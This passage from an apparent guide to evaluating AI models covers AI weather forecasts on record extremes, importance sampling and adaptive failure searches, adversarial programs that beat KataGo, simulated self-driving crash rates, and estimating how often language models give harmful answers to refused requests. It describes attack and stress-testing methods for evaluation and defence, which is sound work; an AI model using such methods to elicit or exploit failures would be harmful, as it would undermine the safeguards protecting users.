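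The apparent shortfall also grows with the margin, from 5.6 degrees on days above 41°C to 6.6 on days above 42°C. The increase is nearly linear, like the pattern Zhang and colleagues took as a sign of a cap, but this forecast has no cap and contains no mistake. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) derives the general result that any correct forecast of the mean will look too low on days chosen because they turned out hot.

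A bad forecast can look excellent on the record days. A forecaster who said 41°C every day would have a typical error (root mean square) of 0.7 degrees on those days, compared with 4.8 for the perfect mean. Over all days, the forecaster's typical error would be 5.4 degrees, compared with 2.0 for the perfect mean. A forecaster judged only on extreme days does best by always predicting an extreme, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

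The dilemma matters for these AI models because developers usually train them to minimise squared error, and forecasting the mean of the possible outcomes does this. HRES instead calculates one possible course of the weather.

Zhang and colleagues took steps to address the dilemma. They reported errors over all days and compared the models' trade-offs between missed records and false alarms. They also repeated one comparison using only cases where both HRES and GraphCast had predicted a record, and HRES still did better.

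The dilemma also can't explain the whole result. If HRES's forecasts were random draws from the same range of temperatures, they too would average 36°C on the record days, and their typical error on those days would be 5.2 degrees, slightly larger than the mean's. HRES's advantage must have come from something else. It might have had better information, predicted records too often or had more favourable reference data, or the AI models might really have been too cautious.

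### Counting misses and false alarms

In October 2026, Biegert, Zhang (who also led the original study) and colleagues examined some of these possibilities in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* They compared HRES with three AI models on the weather of 2022, starting every forecast from the same estimate of current conditions and checking it against the same data. The table gives their results for heat records, combining forecasts from 1 to 10 days ahead.

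| Model | Share of records missed | Share of record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast for each one that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES missed the fewest records, but it predicted 50% more records than occurred, and about two-thirds of its warnings were wrong. A test on record days alone would show its low miss rate but none of its false alarms. However, excess warnings can't explain its advantage on cold and wind records, because it predicted about the right number of those, while the AI models predicted far too few.

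A fairer score has to include the ordinary days without letting them swamp the extremes. Threshold-weighted scores do this. For a forecast that gives probabilities, the calculation considers every temperature above the record. At each one, it compares the forecast probability that the day will be hotter with what happened, counting 1 if the day was hotter and 0 if not. It squares the differences and adds them up:

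S = ∫ᵤ^∞ (P(z) − o(z))² dz

Here u is the record, P(z) is the forecast probability of a temperature above z, and o(z) is 1 if the observed temperature was above z and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better. The score covers only temperatures above the record, but it includes every day, so a confident forecast of a record that doesn't occur also raises it.

The next table applies this score to the earlier example. The honest forecast gives the true range of temperatures each day, and the alarmist forecast gives 41°C a probability of 100%.

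| Forecast | Record days (2.3%) | Other days | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.73 | 0.0002 | 0.017 |
| Alarmist | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The alarmist forecast wins on record days and is nearly 60 times worse overall.

Biegert and colleagues used a version of this score for forecasts that give a single number. HRES was generally the best of the four models on record days alone, but the worst on the threshold-weighted score for forecasts further ahead. That score also has a bias, because it penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss by the same distance. For a flood or heat warning, where a miss usually does more harm, an evaluator might want the opposite weighting.

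A third approach measures how much information a forecast contains, even when the number itself is wrong. If a model's forecasts of 38°C have often come before days above 40°C, a forecaster who knows this can issue a warning at 38°C. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, used this kind of relationship to convert each model's forecasts into probabilities, which they graded with a threshold-weighted score. On weather from 2020, GraphCast beat HRES for every kind of monthly record and at every forecast length. They fitted the conversion to the same days they scored, so the result measures a model's potential rather than what a weather service would have achieved.

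In the October comparison, which also used this method, HRES led for short forecasts but not consistently for longer ones. Overall, the four models contained similar amounts of information about records, with Pangu-Weather slightly behind. They differed mostly in how readily they predicted a record, which is easier to correct than missing information.

### AI models that forecast probabilities

An ensemble consists of dozens of forecasts for the same moment, and the share of them above the record serves as a probability. This avoids comparing a mean with a single run. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on land in 2022, using threshold-weighted scores and ERA5 as the reference. They also raised the threshold beyond the record, in units of the monthly extreme's year-to-year standard deviation. The table shows how much better the AI ensembles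 scored, from the weakest to the strongest.

| Forecast | At the record | Two standard deviations beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, 2 days ahead | 18% to 34% | 55% to 62% |
| Heat, 10 days ahead | 2% to 10% | 26% to 46% |
| Cold, 2 days ahead | 34% to 41% | 20% to 42% |

Wind was harder. For two-day forecasts with the threshold at the record, three of the AI ensembles were 16% to 19% better than the physics-based one, but the fourth, GenCast-mini, was 29% worse. For ten-day forecasts with the threshold two standard deviations beyond the record, two of those three were about 5% worse. Only ArchesWeatherGen was better than the physics-based ensemble at every threshold and forecast length.

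The AI ensembles' growing lead for heat came mainly from raising fewer false alarms. In its two-day forecasts, the physics-based ensemble predicted heat two standard deviations beyond the record 8.3 times as often as it occurred. There were only 28 cases of such heat in the whole year, and some of them probably belong to the same heatwave. On those 28 cases, the forecasts of WeatherNext 2, one of the four AI ensembles, were 18% worse than the physics-based ones. Avoiding false alarms is a real skill, but it is different from predicting the heatwaves that occur. WeatherNext 2 did better on extreme cold. On the 203 cases equally far beyond the cold record, its threshold-weighted error was about half that of the physics-based ensemble.

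In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) used a finer grid to test two AI ensembles on heat in 2022. Three days ahead, the AI ensembles' probabilities for a record had a mean squared error over all days that was 21% and 24% lower than the physics-based ensemble's. Depending on the forecast length, 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI ensembles.

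A standard statistical correction, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, cut the physics-based ensemble's figure to between 9% and 16%. The corrected ensemble then predicted too many records, and the AI ensembles still did better on scores that count false alarms. Even so, comparing a carefully tuned AI model with an uncorrected rival would exaggerate the difference between them.

### When the reference data decide the winner

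No one measures the temperature in every grid cell, so evaluators check forecasts against an estimate. They usually use either ERA5, which most AI weather models are trained on, or ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather from which HRES starts its forecasts. The two often disagree about extremes. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 were in both.

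In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues checked the AI models against ERA5 but checked HRES against the operational analysis, which is common practice. Van Velthoven and colleagues went back to forecasts for 2020 and checked both kinds of model against the same reference. The table shows typical errors in two-day forecasts of the same set of records, in degrees for heat and cold and metres per second for wind.

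| Record | HRES, against ERA5 | GraphCast, against ERA5 | HRES, against operational analysis | GraphCast, against operational analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 2.27 | 1.42 | 0.87 | 1.40 |
| Cold | 2.51 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Wind | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.16 | 1.51 |

For heat and cold, each model scores better when judged against the data closest to its own. The forecasts and the chosen days are identical in both halves of the table, so the forecaster's dilemma can't explain the reversal. The reversal for heat also appeared when the researchers used only cases where both models had predicted a record, so the precaution Zhang and colleagues took against the dilemma did not protect against this problem. Their study used a finer grid, so the figures are not directly comparable, but their original result for temperature clearly depends on the reference data.

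The AI ensembles' advantage also depends on the choice of dataset. When Van Velthoven and colleagues switched to the operational analysis, three of the four ensembles mostly fell behind the physics-based one at the heat record, though they generally led again beyond it. The ensembles that Wessel and colleagues tested had been tuned to the operational analysis, and they lost much of their lead when the researchers used ERA5 instead.

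Measurements from 5,778 weather stations offer a more independent check. Both of these AI ensembles predicted the heat records measured there better than the physics-based one, by 7% to 10% three days ahead and by 16% to 19% half a day later. The check is not completely independent, because both reference datasets also use the stations' measurements, but neither AI model trained directly on those measurements.

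### What remains of the criticism

Some AI models can forecast record-breaking weather, at least for heat and cold. Errors that grow with the size of the record are poor evidence that a model has a cap on how extreme its forecasts can be, since a perfect forecast of the mean would show them too.

Some of the criticism still holds. AI models that give a single number predict too few records, so a warning service that used those numbers without adjusting them would miss more records. For wind, these models also had larger errors than HRES on observed records, whichever reference Van Velthoven and colleagues used. That result depends partly on how they chose the cases, because the AI models had smaller errors against ERA5 when both kinds of model had predicted a wind record.

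The FourCastNet experiment is also valid, even though Sun and colleagues chose storms that had turned out extreme. They tested all their models on the same storms against the same reference data, and the control models forecast those storms fairly well. Testing only on real Category 5 storms doesn't measure false alarms, but this can't explain why models trained without strong cyclones predicted that a strengthening storm would weaken.

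The newer results are consistent with this experiment, because a local record can lie within the range of a global model's training data. A temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and FourCastNet did use strong cyclones from one ocean to forecast those in another. Some of the AI models had also trained on weather after 2017, the last year that Zhang and colleagues used to define a record. Wessel and colleagues say their findings don't rule out limits on extrapolation. Retraining an ensemble model without the hottest days from anywhere in the world would test directly for such limits.

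These studies provide little evidence about the effect of model size. GenCast-mini, a light version of a larger model, beat the physics-based ensemble on temperature records but not on wind. It also uses a coarser grid than the full version and was trained on older data than the other AI ensembles, so its weaker results on wind may have nothing to do with having fewer parameters.

### Choosing cases for a stress test

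Stress tests should select cases by what was known when the model gave its answer, not by how they turned out. The insurer can safely test a model on letters that report a death, because the letter contains that information. It can't safely test a model that predicts the final cost of claims on only those that turned out to be expensive. Suppose that, of 100 claims that look alike at first, 98 settle for £2,000 each and two grow to £50,000 each. The correct estimate of their average cost is £2,960. If the insurer tested only the two that grew, this estimate would look £47,040 too low, and a model that predicted £50,000 for every claim would look perfect.

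The insurer should instead test the model on all the claims that looked alike at the start, or on all those whose first letter mentions a head injury. It can then count the large claims the model missed and the small ones it overestimated, and weight each error by its cost.

To test whether a model can extrapolate, the insurer can fine-tune one version without any claims above £20,000 and a control version with some of them. This costs far less than retraining a weather model, but it shows only the effect of the fine-tuning data. If the correct answers are estimates, such as an adjuster's valuations of open claims, the insurer should repeat the comparison with a second adjuster's figures before trusting the ranking.

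## Searching for failures and estimating how common they are

A stress test covers only the kinds of case someone thought to include. To find others, an evaluator can search for failures by trying many inputs and concentrating on those that bring the model closest to failing. A successful search shows that a failure exists but not how often it will occur, because the search favours inputs that cause trouble. To estimate the rate, the evaluator must know how likely each input was to be selected for the test and how likely it is to occur in use.

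*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats finding failures and estimating how common they are as separate tasks, and adds a third, finding the most likely failure. A developer who wants to improve a model can start from any failure. An insurer deciding whether to use the model also needs to know the failure rate, since a failure on one letter in a million may not matter.

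### Oversampling and reweighting

The simplest way to measure performance on rare inputs is to test more of them than would arrive by chance, then correct for this in the overall result:

1. Divide the inputs into kinds and use a random sample of live inputs to find each kind's share.
2. Decide how many of each kind to test, and choose them at random from within the kind.
3. Measure the model's accuracy on each kind, then combine these figures in the weighted sum described earlier, using the shares from step 1.

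The insurer's small model got 40% of 20 unusual letters right, with a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6/20), or 11 points. With 500 unusual letters, the standard error would be 2.2 points. If accuracy on them stayed at 40%, the model would score 77% across the 980 ordinary and 500 unusual letters combined, but that score would be unrealistic because unusual letters are overrepresented. Weighting the two groups by their original shares, 98% and 2%, restores the benchmark score of 94.9%.

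The extra letters barely improve the precision of that overall score, because it depends mostly on ordinary letters. They help much more if unusual letters make up a tenth of the live post, reducing the standard error of the predicted 90.4% from 1.2 points to 0.6.

The insurer would have to read about 25,000 randomly chosen letters to find 500 unusual ones. It could search its archive for words such as "executor", but it would miss unusual letters without those words, which may be harder for the model. It should therefore also take a random sample of the remaining letters, and weight each group's results by its size in the archive.

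### Importance sampling

Importance sampling extends this idea by giving every input its own weight. Let p(x) be the probability that input x occurs in use and q(x) the probability that the test chooses it. After n tests, the estimated failure rate is

F = (1/n) Σ fᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where fᵢ is 1 if the model fails on input xᵢ and 0 if it does not. A failure on an input that the test chooses 100 times as often as it occurs therefore counts as a hundredth of a failure.

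Suppose one letter in 10,000 mixes two languages, and the model misdirects half of these letters and no others. Its failure rate is 5 in 100,000, so a random test of 1,000 letters has a 95% chance of containing no failures. If the insurer makes half of its 1,000 test letters bilingual, each bilingual letter has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. With 250 failures, the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/1,000, which matches the true rate of 5 in 100,000. Its standard error is about 0.3 in 100,000. Random sampling would need about 6.7 million letters to be as precise.

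*Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) points out that the method works only if the test has some chance of choosing every input on which the model might fail. Even then, the chance may be too small. Suppose the model also fails on every letter that contains a table. One live letter in 1,000 contains one, but the test chooses such letters only once in 100,000, which gives them a weight of 100. About 99% of tests with 1,000 letters will include none and miss this failure. In most of the others, a single letter will add 10 percentage points to the estimated failure rate, when it should add 0.1. The estimates are right on average, but almost every one is badly wrong. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage.

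One safeguard is to draw a fifth of the test letters from the ordinary post. Then q(x) is always at least a fifth of p(x), so no weight can exceed 5.

### Adaptive search

Both methods so far require the evaluator to know roughly where the failures are. In an adaptive search, each result guides the next test. *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025) describes one for driving software, which starts with random traffic situations and then draws new ones from the regions most likely to be dangerous. The insurer could do something similar:

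1. Run the model on 200 varied letters.
2. Score each letter by the probability that the model gave to the correct department.
3. Keep the 20 letters with the lowest scores.
4. Make ten new versions of each, for example by adding a second request or removing the subject line, and check which department is now correct.
5. Run the new versions and repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

The score matters because a plain pass or fail gives the search nothing to follow until it finds its first failure.

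Some adaptive search methods can estimate a failure rate, although the share of their tests that fail is not itself that rate. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of driving tests in industry, describes subset simulation, which breaks a rare failure into a series of less rare steps. Suppose one random drive in ten brings two cars within 10 metres of each other, one in ten of those brings them within 5 metres, and so on through five levels to a collision. The collision rate is then 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Running 1,000 drives at each level takes 5,000 drives, whereas random testing would need about 300,000 for a 95% chance of at least one collision. Engineers who use such techniques told the reviewers that the main difficulty is the very large number of details that can vary in a traffic situation.

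### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

The clearest case of a search exposing failures in a strong specialised system comes from the board game Go. KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any person. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo.

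The attacking program started with random parameters and played a fixed copy of KataGo. It could query the copy's neural network to predict its replies, but had no access to the network's parameters. An untrained program would lose every game and learn little, so it first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. The first attack it found led KataGo to end the game too soon. The researchers blocked that attack, ran the search again and found a more serious weakness. KataGo misjudges some positions in which its own stones form a large ring, and fails to protect them.

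KataGo examines possible continuations before each move, and examining more of them makes it stronger. The attacker won all 1,048 games against a version that did not search ahead. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough for superhuman play, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Amateur players can beat the attacker, so it was not winning by playing good Go. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before it lost, so monitoring that estimate would not have given early warning of the failure.

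Without further training, the attacker also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. A human expert who studied the attacker's games beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time without help from a computer. Other people have since used the method against several programs.

KataGo's developers responded by adding examples of the losing positions to its training. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a version that examined 32 positions per move, but training the attacker further restored much of its success. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested that defence on later versions of KataGo and also tried two other defences. One alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, and the other replaced KataGo's type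 of neural network with a transformer, the type used in language models.

| Defended program | Positions examined per move | Games won by a retrained or new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

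(The first figure comes from Wang and colleagues, and the third from *Beyond the Board*, the research group's own summary.)

Each defence worked well against the attacks it had been built for, and some also made new attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of games against the program from the nine rounds when the program examined 512 positions, but 4% when it examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness involving a rule against repeating positions. Exploiting it won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 positions.

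*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025) describes a later design that mixes the two kinds of network. The design cut the attack's estimated chance of success from 70% to 24%. That estimate comes from 24 recorded games, not from a new attacker trained against the design, so it probably overstates the protection. KataGo has since adopted transformer networks, according to AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. The win rates in the table do not apply to these networks.

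These results are strong evidence that a model can perform excellently on average and still have a systematic weakness. They do not show that specialisation causes the weakness, because the experiments included no general model of similar strength. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play training, in which a program plays only against opponents that share its blind spots.

The case also shows why a failure rate depends on who chooses the inputs. People had played against KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. The failure was therefore very rare in ordinary games, but an opponent who knew about it could cause it almost at will. The insurer likewise needs two estimates of the failure rate, one for honest customers and one for anyone who would profit from a misdirected letter.

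### Collisions in simulated driving

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) compares random testing with two adaptive searches on the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts into the truck's lane while random errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The first search, adaptive stress testing (AST), uses reinforcement learning to find errors that cause a collision, with a reward for choosing likely ones. The second, DiFS, generates many sets of errors, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, trains a generator on those and repeats.

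| Method | Runs | Share ending in a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% | |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |

(The costs leave out 1,000 training runs for each search.)

All three rows describe the same software, so neither 3.1% nor 94.6% is the truck's crash rate. The rule of three puts the upper limit from the random runs at about 0.15%. AST found collisions far more efficiently, but nearly all of them followed one pattern and required much less likely errors. DiFS found more varied collisions, with errors about as likely as those in the random runs. Even a reweighted estimate would not be a real crash rate, because Warner and colleagues took the size of the errors from a safety requirement instead of measuring a real sensor.

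*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a University of Michigan study, estimated a failure rate for Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on a simulated route with junctions and roundabouts. Part I (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. The other simulated drivers behave as real traffic data suggest and occasionally fail to notice a nearby vehicle. At each moment, the program finds the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes its dangerous moves more probable. To correct for this, the method divides the natural probability of the vehicles' moves at each moment by their probability in the test, then multiplies these ratios together to get a weight for the whole lap.

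After about 3,500 laps and 936 hours of computing, the estimated crash rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, or one crash every 332 miles. Human drivers in Michigan average about one every 333,000 miles. The system's estimated rate is about a thousand times higher, so even with a large error in the estimate, it would still crash more often than human drivers.

Testing a better system would require a more accurate simulation. The simulated human drivers crashed at a rate of 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ per mile, close to the real rate of 3.00 × 10⁻⁶. But the researchers had adjusted the drivers' mistakes to match crash statistics, so the agreement is weaker evidence than an independent prediction would be. They also gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users, so the test left out any errors from its cameras and other sensors.

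The same researchers ran Autoware through 14 kinds of fixed scenario, and it passed six. It collided in 79% of cases where a pedestrian crossed the road away from a crossing. These results show which skills are weak, but as *TeraSim* (2025) explains, they can't be used to estimate a crash rate because the mix of scenarios doesn't match natural driving. Driving whole laps also revealed failures that nobody had planned for. In one small roundabout, Autoware stopped and got stuck only when another vehicle was in a particular position. Its developers then fixed the fault.

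### Rare harmful answers from language models

Because a language model's answers vary from run to run, a failure may be rare even when the input is common. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured this with 313 harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. For each request, they recorded each model's most predictable answer, then sampled 10,000 answers.

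| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The smallest model did worst, but Olmo 3 7B did better than a model twice its size, so training clearly matters too.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues therefore used importance sampling. They sampled from an altered copy of each model that gives harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered copy. Both probabilities can be calculated because a language model computes the probability of every token it writes. With 500 to 1,000 weighted answers per request, the estimates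 generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers, including some rates of around 1 in 10,000.

The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures. A failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 10,000 answers, and the researchers left out requests whose ordinary sample contained no failures. Errors by the judge, another language model, also matter more as failures become rarer. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if the model being tested were perfectly safe. People should therefore read the flagged answers before anyone relies on the right-hand column of the table.

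The wording of a request had a large effect on the estimated chance of a harmful answer. Another model reworded each request in 25 ordinary ways, without trying to trick the models being tested. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated chance rose from about 1 in 7 million to about 1 in 700 with the worst rewording. Choosing the worst of 25 estimates exaggerates the change somewhat, but the rate for one wording is clearly a poor guide to the rate for the same request worded differently.

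The researchers then used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and predicted it well. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request were probably in both parts. As with the insurer's near-identical letters, the result may not hold for requests on new subjects.

The method requires access to the model's parameters, and Angell and colleagues did not test reasoning models or long conversations. The newer method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) needs no altered copy. It samples from the original model and regularly shifts effort towards unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure. Searching over inputs remains harder. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers failures with probabilities between 1 in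 100,000 and 1 in a billion. It reports that importance sampling over inputs often finds no input that triggers the rarest failures, and so estimates their probability as zero.

### What a search can miss

A search can find only failures caused by inputs its generator can produce. The truck searches changed only the apparent position of one nearby vehicle, so they could not have found a failure caused by a pedestrian or a faulty traffic light. Searches also tend to return to the first kind of failure they find, as *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) reports for several common methods. An evaluator can reduce this problem by fixing or excluding each failure and searching again, as the Go researchers did, or by using several search methods.

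A search that finds no failures is weak evidence that a model is sound. During the nine rounds of attack and defence, three of the attackers did poorly against the versions of KataGo they were trained to beat. Those versions looked robust, but the final attacker beat all of them. In the truck study, the researchers ran AST with four learning rates, which control how quickly the search adapts. AST caused collisions in 96% of runs with the two middle rates, but in only 3% with the highest and the lowest. An evaluator who had tried only one of those two extreme rates might have concluded that the truck was much safer than it was.

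### Judging whether a found input is realistic

Some inputs that make a model fail would never occur in use. Another research group attacked the Go program KataGo by adding two moves to the board. Wang and colleagues criticise this attack because the resulting game record included a bad move by KataGo that it would not have chosen. Their own attacker could only make legal moves, so every losing position arose in a real game.

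The insurer can check the letters its search finds in several ways:

- Mix them with real letters and ask clerks, who do not know which are which, to pick out the artificial ones. If the clerks can do so easily, the letters are probably unrealistic.
- Ask other clerks to sort them. If competent people disagree about the right department, the model's answer may not be a failure. In the truck study, four of the nine collisions found by DiFS were physically unavoidable, and only five were the planner's fault.
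- Look for similar letters in the archive, which also gives a rate.

Suppose the search shows that the model often misdirects letters quoting an old style of policy number. In a random sample of 10,000 archived letters not used in the search, the insurer finds 30 of this kind, and the model misdirects 18 of them. The estimated rate of this failure is 18 in 10,000, or 0.18%, with a 95% interval of about 0.11% to 0.28%. The model's total failure rate will be higher, because it makes other errors too. If someone could profit from this failure, they could trigger it deliberately and make it more common than it was in the archived letters.

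### Setting a search budget

The number of tests should depend on how easily the search can find the kind of failure the evaluator is worried about. If each test has a probability h of revealing that failure, the evaluator needs about 3/h tests for a 95% chance of finding it (the rule of three). For a failure that affects one letter in 10,000, random testing needs about 30,000 letters, while a search that raises the chance to 1 in 100 per test needs about 300.

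The evaluator can't know h, but can estimate it by planting a weakness. The insurer could fine-tune a copy of the model to misdirect one unusual kind of letter, then ask someone who doesn't know which kind to run the search. If that person doesn't find it in 300 tests, the budget is too small or the search is poor. The evaluator should plant several weaknesses of varying difficulty, since real failures may be harder to find than invented ones.

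When nobody is trying to cause a failure, its cost sets a sensible upper limit on spending to find it. If the insurer receives 100,000 letters a year, the model fails on one in 10,000, and each failure costs £500, the total is £5,000 a year. Spending much more than that on the search would not be worthwhile unless the model will be in use for several years.

Determined opponents require a different calculation because they can keep searching after the evaluator stops. Of the attackers that won many games against the Go program from the nine rounds, one took less than 5% of the computation used to train that program, and another took 26%. An unsuccessful search is not reassuring if the evaluator uses far less computation than a likely opponent would. The report of any search should state how many tests it ran, how much computation they took, which kinds of input the generator could produce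 and how many planted weaknesses the search found.

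## Comparing a small model fairly with a larger one

There are several ways to measure how much worse a model does on unusual inputs than on ordinary ones, and the choice can change which of two models looks more brittle. Suppose the insurer's small model falls from 80% accuracy on ordinary letters to 70% on unusual ones, while its large model falls from 90% to 80%. Both lose 10 points, so by that measure they are equally brittle. But the large model's error rate doubles, from 10% to 20%, while the small model's rises by half, from 20% to 30%, which makes the large model look more brittle. As a share of starting accuracy, the small model loses slightly more (12.5%, compared with 11.1%), so it looks more brittle by that measure. Anyone comparing the models should therefore publish all four accuracies.

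A weak model's score may also fall only slightly because it was already low, as with the smallest models in the synonym test on MMLU. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for software that predicts how road users will move, therefore compares each model with two references. Comparing it with a naive predictor that has no map and no information about other road users shows whether the model is still useful. The second reference is a copy of the same model trained without the shift, which shows how much the shift worsened the model's predictions.

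Early evidence that larger language models are more robust came from raw drops in accuracy. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), the accuracy of small InstructGPT models fell by up to 36% when the test text came from different sources, while a larger model's fell by 4% and the largest model's did not change significantly. Each score came from only 100 examples. The smallest model also started at 80% accuracy, compared with 93% for the largest, so the experiment could not separate robustness from ordinary accuracy.

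### Effective robustness

Models that do well on ordinary inputs usually do well on unusual ones too, so it is fairer to compare a model's accuracy on unusual inputs with that of other models that have the same accuracy on ordinary ones. Here the evaluator tests many models, instead of one model at different stages of training, on both kinds of input and fits a curve, β, that predicts accuracy on unusual inputs from accuracy on ordinary ones. A model's effective robustness is again its actual accuracy on unusual inputs minus the accuracy that β predicts.

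Suppose that models scoring 80% on ordinary letters typically score 66% on unusual ones, and models scoring 90% typically score 80%. The small model's 70% is then 4 points better than expected, and the large model's 80% is exactly as expected. By this measure the small model is more robust, although the large one is still more accurate on unusual letters. (A straight line through these points would predict an accuracy of −4% for a model that scores 30%. To avoid such results, researchers commonly fit the line to ln(p/(1 − p)) instead of to the accuracy p.)

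Effective robustness comes from image recognition. Researchers who rebuilt the test sets of well-known benchmarks noticed that models' scores on the old and new versions, plotted against each other, lay close to a straight line. In 2020, Taori and colleagues took many models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested them on several similar collections. They proposed measuring each model's distance from the line. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) applied the method to language, fitting the line to fully fine-tuned models. Because the line is fitted to them, those models have an effective robustness of about zero on average, and using a different reference group could change the result.

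*CNS-Bench* (2025) applied similar reasoning to model size, testing image classifiers of one design but different numbers of parameters on gradually increasing disturbances. The larger models lost less accuracy because they were better classifiers to begin with. Once the researchers allowed for accuracy on undisturbed images, the number of parameters no longer explained the difference.

Adjusting for ordinary accuracy can hide part of the benefit of size if the larger model's extra parameters are the reason for its higher accuracy. A buyer who chooses the larger classifier still gets fewer errors on disturbed images.

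The line can also mislead when models have different training data. CLIP, an OpenAI image model trained on pictures and captions from the web, seemed unusually robust when researchers used ImageNet as the ordinary test, but ImageNet is a natural choice only for models trained on it. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) used an ordinary test for each kind of training data, which turns the line into a plane, and found no gain in effective robustness for CLIP. The insurer would have the same problem if it compared a model fine-tuned on its letters with a general model, because only the first was trained on letters like those in the ordinary test. It could add a second ordinary test, such as general business correspondence.

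For some shifts, no useful line relates ordinary accuracy to accuracy on shifted inputs. The CLIP paper lists certain kinds of image damage as examples, and notes that models with higher ordinary accuracy sometimes do worse on shifted inputs. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) found another exception in text from several sources, where the link between the source and the correct label changes. For example, most of one hospital's notes might describe a disease in the training data, but few might once the model is in use. Worst-group accuracy in ordinary tests did not reliably predict worst-group accuracy after the change, but the strength of the change predicted it well. Even where lines exist, a model can lie above one and below another, as Boglioni and colleagues found with their language tests.

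An evaluator should plot the scores before fitting a curve to them. Two or three models are too few to establish a relation, so their accuracies are more informative than a score calculated from them.

### What to keep the same

An evaluator comparing only a few models can instead choose ones that are as alike as possible in everything except size. The best candidates belong to one family and share the same training data. A shared family name doesn't guarantee that the models were trained the same way, because developers often train a family's larger models directly and make the smaller ones by distillation.

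Both models should also receive the same instructions and the same number of solved examples, unlike the models in the Italian medical tests.

The meaning of equal computation depends on the purpose of the comparison. To study the effect of size, the evaluator gives both models the same tools, number of attempts and token limit, and counts unfinished answers separately. Giving both models the same budget in money is more useful for choosing a product. A small model that costs a tenth as much per answer could then make ten attempts for each one the larger model makes, which helps if there is a way to pick out the best attempt.

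If the evaluator trains the models, each size needs several training runs. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) compared 100 training runs of BERT on MNLI. The runs scored similarly on ordinary MNLI questions but very differently on HANS, which checks whether a model uses sentence structure or relies on shortcuts.

### Comparing results item by item

Both models should answer the same questions. Otherwise, one could score higher only because its questions were easier. For example, the insurer could give both models the same 200 unusual letters.

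| | Large model right | Large model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 130 | 14 |
| Small model wrong | 30 | 26 |

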